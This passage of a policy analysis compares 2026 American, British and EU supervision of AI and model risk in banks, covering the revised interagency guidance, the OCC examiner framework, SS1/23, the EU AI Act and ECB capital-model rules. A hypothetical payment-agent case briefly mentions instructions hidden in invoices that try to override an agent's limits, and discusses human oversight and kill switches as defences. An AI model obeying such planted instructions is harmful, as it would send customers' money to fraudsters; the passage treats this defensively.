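While European and British authorities were gaining powers over banks' suppliers, American supervisors were loosening their guidance to banks. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. They left out generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC covered some of what they had left out in a document for its bank examiners.

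### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as its reasons for the change. The main ideas of the 2011 guidance remain. Banks still validate and monitor models and compare their estimates with outcomes, and reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough influence to get a model changed. But the agencies narrowed the scope and loosened several details.

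| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods, without spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI or agents |
| Review | Every model at least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes require |

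The guidance may also matter to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many complex models or its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is formally addressed to every bank the FDIC supervises, whatever its size.

A model's materiality still determines how strict its controls are. The agencies now base materiality on the model's exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the output, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes.

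Each bank decides for itself which models are material, so many small models can escape attention. For example, a bank with forty scorecards, each used for $50 million of loans, could reasonably call every one immaterial, although together they cover $2 billion of lending. If all forty take income figures from the same data vendor, one error in those figures affects them all. The agencies say that assessing models in aggregate, including the data and assumptions they share, is sound practice, but this depends on the bank looking for those links.

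Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies accept, however, that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A jump in unemployment could create such a need, because the old default model would no longer work. The FSB had warned that large errors are most likely in a crisis, so the bank would be wise to cap the size of the loans the unvalidated model can approve.

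The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on how a bank organises its risk staff. This helps a bank that has capable reviewers but no separate validation department. But it makes an examiner's job harder, because an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether a validator reports to the developer, but has to read the validator's work to judge its rigour.

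Random forests and other traditional AI remain in scope. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or a benchmark model may be more useful to a validator.

The new text sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promised that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations they adopted in 2021 had already limited the role of guidance in this way. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* explains that an examiner can't criticise a bank only for deviating from the guidance, but can do so if weak controls are linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of law. Examiners can probably show that link most easily after the bank has lost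 money.

### What covers generative AI instead

The 2011 guidance arguably covered a language model that produced a score, but since April 2026 the guidance has excluded language models whatever their output. The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

The boundary is awkward when a bank combines the two kinds of model. Suppose a random forest estimates defaults from twenty variables, one of which is a risk flag that a language model assigns after reading the applicant's file. Only the forest is in scope. But because the agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk, a careful validator would have to test the flag anyway.

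For everything outside the guidance, the agencies left the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management and governance. Several other things still constrain a bank:

- **The law.** Unsafe or unsound practices remain grounds for action whatever the technology. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.
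- **Guidance on suppliers.** The three agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in 2023. It covers bought-in services in general, so a language model from an outside company falls under it.
- **Routine examinations.** By mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches during standard examinations, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

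The agencies also planned a public request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI. In May the law firm Goodwin interpreted the OCC's latest risk report as a sign that guidance on AI was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

State supervisors acted before the OCC. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, so most banks are more likely to be asked the states' questions than the OCC's.

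### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduces a supervisory framework. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners can use the framework now, but the OCC intends to update it regularly.

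The OCC uses "super intelligence" (SI) for the technologies that American law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", although the phrase usually suggests a machine far cleverer than people. The term comes from an executive order published in October 2026. The OCC disclosed that it had used SI to help prepare the framework, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

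The framework is mainly about generative AI and agents, because the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC says the framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America adds that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Many will do so anyway, since it shows what an examiner may ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, recommends it to banks as a guide to how examiners think.

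The main principle is that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. A bank may classify its uses of agents by those consequences, how much agency it has handed over and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

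That example shows a gap in the April guidance, which excludes software that follows fixed rules. Under the framework, an examiner could treat the same software as one of the riskiest systems in the bank.

The OCC sorted sixteen components into six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two of them.

| Pillar | What the examiner wants to know | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
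| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong? | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents an unauthorised or unsafe action? | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches it, and who answers for it? | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
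| Assurance | What evidence is there that the controls work? | Testing, documentation, third-party risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

Examiners are supposed to treat AI as adding to the risks banks already face, not as its own category of risk. A lending assistant that misleads credit officers adds to credit risk, and a chatbot that gives unlawful advice adds to compliance risk. The bank is supposed to manage each risk under its existing framework. This spares banks a separate bureaucracy for AI, but nobody has to add up the risk that AI contributes across the bank.

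### Model risk, testing and suppliers

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC regards certain principles of model risk management as instructive for language models, but does not simply apply the April guidance to them. It lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its risk management to four features of a use: its potential consequences, how fast it changes, its non-determinism (the same input can give different outputs), and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

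The 2011 guidance was hard to apply to language models partly because their output can vary even when the input is the same. This variation alone changes how much testing a bank needs. Suppose a model omits an applicant's second loan in 5 per cent of its summaries of a particular file. A validator who runs the file once will probably see a correct summary. The probability of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, in twenty runs and about 95 per cent in sixty. The framework gives a bank a reason to do the extra runs for a lending tool and skip them for one that drafts invitations, but each bank still chooses the number.

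The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on materiality. After launch, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, because an agent that performs very well on average can still occasionally make a disastrous mistake.

The OCC placed suppliers under assurance, alongside testing and audit, so examiners look at what evidence the bank has about a system it bought. Other components also cover suppliers. A bank's inventory may record where a system came from, which may affect its risk rating. The bank may review privacy again whenever the model or provider changes, and its internal reports may cover concentrations. If a vendor replaced the model inside a lending product without changing the product's name, an examiner who compared the inventory with the vendor's release notes could discover that the bank had rated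 and tested a model it no longer used.

### In the loop or on the loop

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, someone actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and how easily the bank can reverse an action.

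"Practical ability" is the demanding part of the second definition. An employee who has a stop button but sees only daily totals learns about a bad payment the next morning, after the money has gone. The distinction also helps banks address doubts about reviewers who approve hundreds of outputs a day, because a bank can require approval only for a few serious actions and monitor the rest.

### A payment agent in a high tier

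The OCC's framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The following hypothetical case applies the classification factors to an agent that a national bank offers to business customers. The agent reads the invoices they receive, matches each one to an order and pays it. It makes 2,000 payments worth a total of $8 million in an eight-hour day.

| Factor | Payment agent | Internal drafting assistant |
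|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Money goes to the wrong company | An employee corrects a sentence |
| Reversibility | Difficult once the payment settles | Easy |
| Autonomy | Sends payments without asking | Writes when an employee asks |
| Permissions | Customers' accounts and the payment system | One document |

The payment agent belongs in a high tier and the drafting assistant in a low one. The agent would stay in a high tier even if fixed rules replaced its language model, because it would still move money out of the account.

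Before launch, the bank writes down what the agent may do. The agent may pay suppliers that the customer has already approved, but it may not add a payee, and it must stop if the bank details on an invoice have changed, which is a common sign of fraud. The bank builds these limits into the payment system so that an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot override them. The OCC's framework supports this by suggesting that an agent's permissions be treated as part of what an attacker can exploit.

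The bank requires human approval for payments above $25,000. Suppose there are 80 of these a day, averaging $50,000. At six minutes each, they take one employee eight hours, and that employee reviews 4 per cent of all payments but half of the money.

A human on the loop monitors the other 1,920 payments, which carry $4 million a day, or $500,000 an hour. If that person needs 45 minutes to notice a fault, up to $375,000 may already have gone. The bank could hold every payment for an hour so that the monitor has time to cancel it. The delay would make most errors reversible, and the bank might then argue for a lower tier, but customers would lose some of the speed they are paying for.

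Staff who did not build the agent test it with forged invoices before launch and again after the supplier changes the model. If the agent pays the wrong company once in 10,000 payments, its accuracy is 99.99 per cent, but it makes such a mistake about once every five working days. Because the average would look very good despite these mistakes, the bank also has to track returned payments and customers' complaints.

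To test its resilience, the bank practises switching the agent off. If staff can process 300 invoices a day by hand, 1,700 are left waiting on the first day, and the bank needs a rule for which to pay first.

An examiner could ask about each of these controls, but the framework does not require the bank to adopt any of them. The OCC uses "may" and "could" throughout. If the bank had no hold and no approval threshold, the examiner would have to argue that the omission was unsafe or unsound, or that it broke a law.

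### The case for lighter rules, and the reply

American officials argue that banks also run a risk by adopting technology too slowly. In December 2025 the OCC warned that banks spending too little on innovation may endanger their long-term performance, according to RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, told Congress that the agency wanted AI available to every bank that wished to use it "rather than a privileged few", as quoted in Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The OCC adds in the framework that well-controlled AI can improve fraud detection, lower costs and widen access to financial services.

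The agencies also argued in April that practices effective at one bank may not work at another with different risks. This argument has some merit, because much of the cost of validation is fixed. If a thorough validation costs $150,000, that equals 0.75 per cent of a $20 million loan portfolio but only 0.0075 per cent of a $2 billion one. A small bank that had to pay for it might keep an old scorecard that refuses good customers.

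The April guidance is also part of a wider loosening of supervision. The OCC has proposed raising the asset threshold for its stricter risk governance guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would exempt most large institutions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026).

Critics worry most about limits on examiners' powers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, because they could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-enabled risks grow (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The OCC's own May 2026 risk report lends this concern some support. According to Goodwin, it warned that AI was reducing the skill attackers need and increasing the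 speed and scale of attacks. If an attack takes hours, a supervisor who has to wait for evidence of an unsafe practice may act too late.

Small banks are the other concern. In June 2025, before either document appeared, Better Markets' *Comment Letter OCC Community Bank Digitalization* (2025) supported digitalisation at a sensible pace but warned that a community bank could fail if it digitalised too quickly without the skills to control the risks. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Under the $30 billion threshold, the banks with the fewest specialists get the least detailed advice, although they also tend to have simpler models.

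Some complaints come from the industry. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, challenges banks to name the person accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes without making a phone call first. The framework's governance component does suggest identifying accountable executives and the owner of each use. The Consumer Bankers Association wants clear rules for agents that shop and pay on customers' behalf. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, it points out that electronic payments grew after a federal law set out consumers' protections and who was liable for losses, which is some evidence against the view that fewer rules always help innovation. The business customers in the payment example would also want to know who bears the loss when the agent sends money to a forger.

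Critics cannot yet point to a failure caused by the new texts, and officials cannot yet show that lighter guidance has helped small banks adopt better models. By early December, the April guidance had been in place for less than eight months and the framework for one month.

### How far the American texts match the international reports

The April guidance cites neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee, and its footnotes refer to American law. The OCC cites an executive order, a federal statute and its own April bulletin in the framework's opening summary, but no international body. These omissions are a little surprising because the OCC is a member of the Basel Committee, and a Federal Reserve official chairs the FSB committee behind the sound practices. The United States had requested those practices, and the FSB published the final version twenty days before the framework.

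The framework's content is closer to the FSB's practices than the citations suggest. Both cover inventories, accountability, testing, suppliers and human oversight that varies with the risk. A bank that wrote down when its AI agent must stop for human review, as the OCC suggests, would have something like the approval triggers that the FSB wants.

The United States departs from the Basel Committee mainly on complexity. The Committee listed complexity among the reasons to vary controls, and some banks in its survey validate generative AI more thoroughly even for low-risk purposes. The OCC's example of the drafting assistant suggests lighter review for such purposes, although the April guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk. An American bank could therefore examine a random forest more closely because it is complex, and a far more complex language model less closely because it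 only drafts text. That makes sense as long as staff treat the text as a draft.

The American texts address shared weaknesses much less fully than the international reports do. In the April guidance, aggregate risk means the risk from all of one bank's models, and the framework helps an examiner inspect one bank. The two international bodies also worried about many banks sharing a supplier or a faulty model. The OCC could look for shared suppliers by comparing the concentrations in different banks' internal reports, but it would have to decide to do so.

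*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The April guidance reduces what supervisors ask of a bank that lends only in the United States. A bank with large operations abroad still has to satisfy foreign supervisors, and may find it cheaper to run one strict system everywhere than to keep a lighter one for its American loans.

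## The United Kingdom and the European Union

An American bank that lends in London and Frankfurt must also satisfy British and EU authorities, who disagree with each other and with the Americans about how to deal with AI. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies the same general principles to AI as to every other model. The European Union has a law on AI, and some of its heaviest duties fall on lenders that use AI to judge whether a person can repay a loan.

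The UK and EU approaches did not come from the international reports. The PRA published its principles in May 2023, a year before the Basel Committee's report, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, three months before the FSB's report.

### Five principles for every model

Bankers call the British text SS1/23, after its number as a supervisory statement. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 and has five principles:

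1. The bank defines what counts as a model, lists every model it has and sorts them into tiers by risk.
2. The board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager answers for the whole framework.
3. Developers test a model's data, design and results, and document them well enough for an outside expert to reproduce the model.
4. Validators with no stake in the model's approval review it before use and at intervals afterwards.
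5. The bank has procedures for a model that performs badly, such as adjusting its output or restricting its use.

Most of this resembles the American guidance of 2011, but the PRA's definition of a model is wider because it allows qualitative output. *PS6/23* (2023) says the PRA wanted to cover AI whose output is not a number, including systems that recommend products to customers. A language model that summarises loan files therefore counts as a model in Britain. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based software if important decisions depend on it, whereas the 2026 American guidance excludes both generative AI and fixed rules.

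Each model gets one rating for materiality and another for complexity. Explainability can count towards the complexity rating, so a random forest may face stricter checks than a simple formula used to lend the same amount. The Basel Committee described a similar combination of impact and complexity a year later. Seven respondents to the PRA's consultation found its proposed tiering of models too prescriptive, and the PRA then let each firm choose which factors make a model complex.

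A bank that buys a model must satisfy itself that the model's validation met the bank's internal standards, and must compare the model's outputs with the bank's own outcomes. The PRA accepted that suppliers have no obligation to reveal proprietary information, and asks only for enough documentation to validate the bank's use of the model, though this is still a demanding requirement for a bought language model.

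The principles in SS1/23 apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA had proposed to cover every bank, but narrowed the scope because it had not finished defining its simpler regime for small banks. A digital bank that calculates capital by the standard method could therefore use AI for all its lending decisions without being subject to the principles, although the PRA expects every firm to manage the risks of its models.

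Banks within the scope assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, report to their boards, and show the PRA the results if it asks. In April 2026 the PRA added, in its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), that these expectations are not conditions for approving a capital model. It also extended them to the models these banks use in stress tests, but added nothing on AI.

### What the PRA found when it looked at AI

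When the PRA consulted on the principles, 11 of the 26 respondents answered its question about AI. They broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, though one wanted practical examples of how to explain an AI model. The PRA shared its current thinking at two meetings in October 2025 with risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025).

The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* slides (2025) first report that some firms listed AI models as low complexity in their inventories, even though their own policies rated every AI model as at least medium. Because a model's tier decides how often and how thoroughly a bank checks it, a wrong tier weakens every later control.

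Two PRA researchers, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, tested four post hoc explanation methods, including Shapley values, on four types of model, using data in which they knew the true importance of each variable. In three of the sixteen combinations, a variable whose true rank was 35th or 36th came second in importance. The methods assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is seldom true of loan data, where income, debt and missed payments tend to move together. The PRA concluded that using such tools is likely to mislead people about how a model behaves.

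A lender whose model uses six loosely related variables would probably see smaller distortions than the researchers did. Even so, the finding undermines any bank's case for rating a forest as less complex because it has an explainer.

The PRA also worried about models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. Suppose a bank tests any change of more than 5 per cent in a model's estimates, and the model lowers its default estimates by 2 per cent each month. No single change triggers a test, but after two years an estimated 10 per cent chance of default has fallen to 10 × 0.98^24, or about 6.2 per cent, and the bank now lends to the kind of borrower it used to refuse. Under SS1/23, banks should test such accumulated changes as well as single large ones. The PRA thought that checking such a model every six months might not be enough.

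For sudden failures, it suggested fallback models that the bank has approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches. This partly addresses the FSB's concern that a bank has least time to repair a model in a crisis, because a bank with a tested replacement can postpone the repair. The fallback has to differ from the original, or the same recession will make both fail.

The slides are not formal guidance, and they cite neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote in spring 2026 that the Bank intended to build further on SS1/23 that year.

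### The Bank of England and the whole system

SS1/23 covers individual banks' models. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, set out four concerns about AI in April 2025: its use in banks' and insurers' core decisions, its use in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The list closely resembles the FSB's four vulnerabilities of November 2024. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden noted that the Bank had contributed to the FSB's reports of 2017, 2024 and 2025. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that Britain followed the FSB. Breeden did not cite the Basel Committee's 2024 report.

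By April 2026 the committee believed that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would threaten the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also working with foreign authorities to simulate trading agents and find out when they start to herd and whether changing their objectives would prevent it. These simulations could supply some of the evidence on correlated markets that the FSB lacked, although the results will depend on how the agents are designed.

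In November the committee warned that many agents responding to the same information or interacting across institutions could amplify volatility and put pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### "Wait and see"

The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm. Its concerns included opaque decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, unregulated advice from chatbots and more fraud, according to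 SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

The committee's main demands were stress tests for AI-driven market shocks, the designation of major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of 2026, and detailed FCA guidance by the same date. The guidance would explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should be expected to understand, as BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported.

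Breeden rejected the accusation on 1 April. She listed the Bank's surveys, meetings and international work, and noted that firms had welcomed the PRA's approach. Firms' approval is weak evidence, because the committee's complaint was about harm to customers, and lenders have reason to like rules that let them choose their own controls. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described work on AI scenarios that would inform the Bank's wider tests, but she did not promise the separate exercise that the committee had asked for.

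By December the authorities had gone part of the way on each demand:

- The Treasury designated four cloud companies in July, but no specialist AI developer.
- The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, a set of examples of good and poor practice. They help firms apply existing rules and add no new ones, according to a law firm's note in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).
- The Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test concerns cyber attacks and the disruption they cause, not a market crash in which many trading systems sell at once.

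The MPs had the better argument on pace, at least for system-wide risks. The Bank's main source of figures on AI use is a survey that it and the FCA run every two years, which is a long gap when the Bank expects the risks to grow quickly. The PRA had the stronger case on rules for individual banks, because SS1/23 already covered generative AI when the Treasury Committee began its inquiry, and a new AI rule would have had to repeat most of it.

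### Why the EU treats credit scoring as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to people. It bans a few and attaches strict duties to a list of high-risk uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for including credit scoring. A score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and a model that learns from past decisions can repeat past discrimination, for example against women, ethnic minorities or people with disabilities.

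The AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out fraud detection, credit scores for companies, and models that calculate a bank's capital requirements. Errors in any of these can cost a bank more than errors in a personal loan model, so the Act's idea of risk is quite different from what supervisors call materiality. For example, a bank with £50 billion in assets might use a random forest to make £5 million of small personal loans a year. That is 0.01 per cent of its assets, so the model would probably be placed in a low tier under SS1/23. Under the AI Act, the bank would have the same duties as if the model lent £5 billion, because the Act is concerned with the risk to the applicant.

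The limits of the category are not entirely clear. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that the status of statistical techniques can depend on the facts, such as whether a lender combines them with automated decisions. The three-variable loan formula might fall outside the Act on its own but come under it once software uses the formula to approve loans. The status of an assistant that summarises applicants' files is also uncertain. The Act has an exemption for purely preparatory tasks, but systems that profile people never qualify, and a summary that comments on someone's reliability as a borrower comes close to profiling.

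### What the Act demands, and what banking law already covers

The duties depend on the bank's role. A bank that builds its own credit model may be both its "provider" and its "deployer" (user), while a bank that buys one is usually only the deployer, as EIMF's *EU AI Act* explains. Because banks already had governance rules, lawmakers treated some of the new duties as met if a bank complies with those rules.

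| Duty under the AI Act | For a bank under EU governance rules |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Mostly deemed met, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting of serious incidents |
| Risk management for the AI system | Not deemed met, but the bank can combine it with its existing procedures |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Deemed met |
| Technical documentation and logs | Still required, but the bank keeps them with its banking records |
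| Data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security | Still required |
| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before use | Still required |
| Telling applicants about the system | Still required |

The exemptions mostly concern how a bank organises itself. What it must prove about the model remains.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors in the EU, spent 2025 comparing the Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking law, concentrating on credit scoring. The laws it examined included those on capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payments, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025). It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines (Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*). In 2026 and 2027 it is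 promoting a common approach among the authorities that will enforce the Act.

The absence of contradictions between the AI Act and banking law is a modest result, because the two can still require a bank to do the same work twice. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) noted that the annex to the EBA's letter to the European Commission also identified banking obligations related to requirements for which the Act offers no exemption. Hogan Lovells warns banks not to assume that satisfying their prudential supervisor also satisfies the Act.

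Banks may have trouble managing data for AI. The European Central Bank found only a few examples of banks that had adapted their data management to AI, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. This matters because 92 per cent of EU banks already use AI of some kind and the rest are testing or discussing it, according to the European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025).

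Unlike SS1/23 and the FSB's practices, the Act binds suppliers, which helps banks. A company that sells a credit-scoring system must document it and tell the bank how accurate it is, what its known limits are and how people should oversee it. Since August 2025, developers of foundation models have had a lighter duty to inform firms that build on their models. Banks in the EU can therefore demand by law some of the information that UK banks have to negotiate for.

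### The timetable after the 2026 changes

Banks were supposed to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital rules. The delay would affect the assessment of loan applications, among other uses (Euronews, 2025). It was meant to let companies see the technical standards and official guidelines before they had to comply (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

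The change became law only just in time. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the original deadline. The timetable for banks is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot |
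| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, already checks banks for prohibited uses of AI and for transparency, according to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*. Breaches of the duties for high-risk AI can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas SS1/23 has no comparable scale of fines.

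The delay gives banks sixteen more months, and possibly much longer for models they already use. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system launched before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could launch a random forest model in November 2027 and then avoid improving it to stay outside the Act. Banks and supervisors will probably argue about whether monthly retraining counts as a design change.

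### The ECB's conditions for capital models

Since the Act does not list capital models as high-risk, banking supervisors decide how far banks can use AI in them. The ECB, which directly supervises the largest euro area banks, published a revised guide to these models on 28 July 2025, with a new section on machine learning. The ECB said banks had asked for clarification.

Under the ECB's revised guide, a model must be adequately explainable, and its performance must justify its complexity (A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025)). Management Solutions' *Revised Guide to Internal Models (EGIM)*, a consultancy's summary, also lists standards for data. The guide has no legal force of its own. It sets out how the ECB understands EU law and intends to apply it, which its opening paragraphs call a matter of "transparency". But a bank needs the ECB's permission to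 use a capital model, and may be refused if it ignores the guide. The guide therefore has more force in practice than SS1/23, which the PRA has separated from its approval of capital models.

A complex model can be hard to justify. Suppose that 80 per cent of the time, a simple formula gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen one who repaid, and that a random forest does so 81 per cent of the time. If the bank tests them on 10,000 loans, of which 400 defaulted, the standard error of the formula's figure is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point gain. With 100,000 loans and 4,000 defaults, it falls to about 0.4 points. Testing both models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but a small bank may never have enough defaults to show that its forest is better, even if it is.

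Later in 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggested that authorities consider a similar condition, though theirs would be more lenient on explainability. The ECB said that its revision reflected the EU's new capital rules, including the revised Basel framework. That framework is the Basel Committee's binding commitment on capital, written years before the Committee's 2024 report on digitalisation.

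### One credit model under both regimes

Suppose a British banking group makes personal loans in Manchester and, through a subsidiary, in Lyon. Each business has trained a random forest on its own customers' data, and software makes the lending decisions. SS1/23 applies to the group because it has permission to use its own capital models, and the PRA extends the principles to British groups' overseas subsidiaries. The Lyon model therefore has to meet both British and EU requirements. The table assumes that it launches after the December 2027 deadline.

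| | Manchester, under SS1/23 | Lyon, under SS1/23 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Purpose, data, method, limits, tier, owner and validation findings | The same, plus technical documentation in the Act's format, automatic logs, a declaration that the model conforms and an entry in an EU database |
| Test | Conceptual soundness, alternative models, bad economic scenarios, inappropriate bias in the data, and actual defaults | The same, plus accuracy, robustness and security against the Act's requirements, and the possible effect on applicants' rights |
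| Tell the customer | Nothing | That the bank uses a high-risk AI system in the decision and, on request, its role and the main elements of the decision |

Customers still have rights where the cell is empty. UK data protection law lets people subject to a significant, fully automated decision learn about it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene, and the FCA's consumer rules also apply. But these duties come from other authorities, and a validator working through SS1/23 would not encounter them.

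The two regimes can differ in practice over tests for bias. To test whether the Lyon forest disadvantages disabled applicants, the bank must know who is disabled, and EU data protection law restricts the use of this sensitive data. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using it to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Suppose 500 applicants provide the information, and the forest refuses 30 of the 100 disabled applicants and 80 of the other 400, or 30 per cent against 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the result suggests bias but does not prove it, and the bank needs a bigger sample.

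The bank refused the applicant with a 14 per cent chance of default because another lender had recorded a missed payment by mistake. In Lyon, the bank must tell her that AI was involved, and she can ask for the main elements of the decision. A revised EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, separately gives borrowers assessed automatically a right to an explanation and to human review, so the Act may add less for personal loans than it appears to.

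The bank would probably answer her with Shapley values, the kind of tool the PRA's researchers found unreliable when inputs are related, as income and missed payments usually are. The bank could do better by correcting the record and running the forest again. If the new estimate is below 10 per cent, she gets the loan, and the bank doesn't need to work out how much the missed payment added to the first estimate.

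## Singapore, Canada and India

The European Union passed a law on AI, and Britain applies one set of principles to every model. Supervisors in Singapore, Canada and India chose an approach between the two, covering AI in detailed guidance. This guidance has less force than a law, but examiners can raise it with any firm they supervise. All three texts also apply to small lenders, which the American guidance mostly leaves out and the British principles do not cover.

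| | Singapore | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 7 October 2026 | September 2025 | Draft in June 2026, final text on 3 December 2026 |
| Applies from | October 2027 and October 2028, in two phases | 1 May 2027 | No date reported |
| Generative AI | Yes, by name | Yes, through a wide definition of a model | Yes, by name (draft) |
| Inventory | The firm's AI | Models whose risk is more than negligible | All models, including retired ones (draft) |
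| A supplier's model | The firm answers for it, with controls in proportion to the risk | The firm treats it under the same framework as its own | The lender validates it, whatever the supplier has certified |
| Explanation | More for more material uses | Depends on the model's use and risk | The lender sets thresholds, higher for material decisions (draft) |

### Singapore

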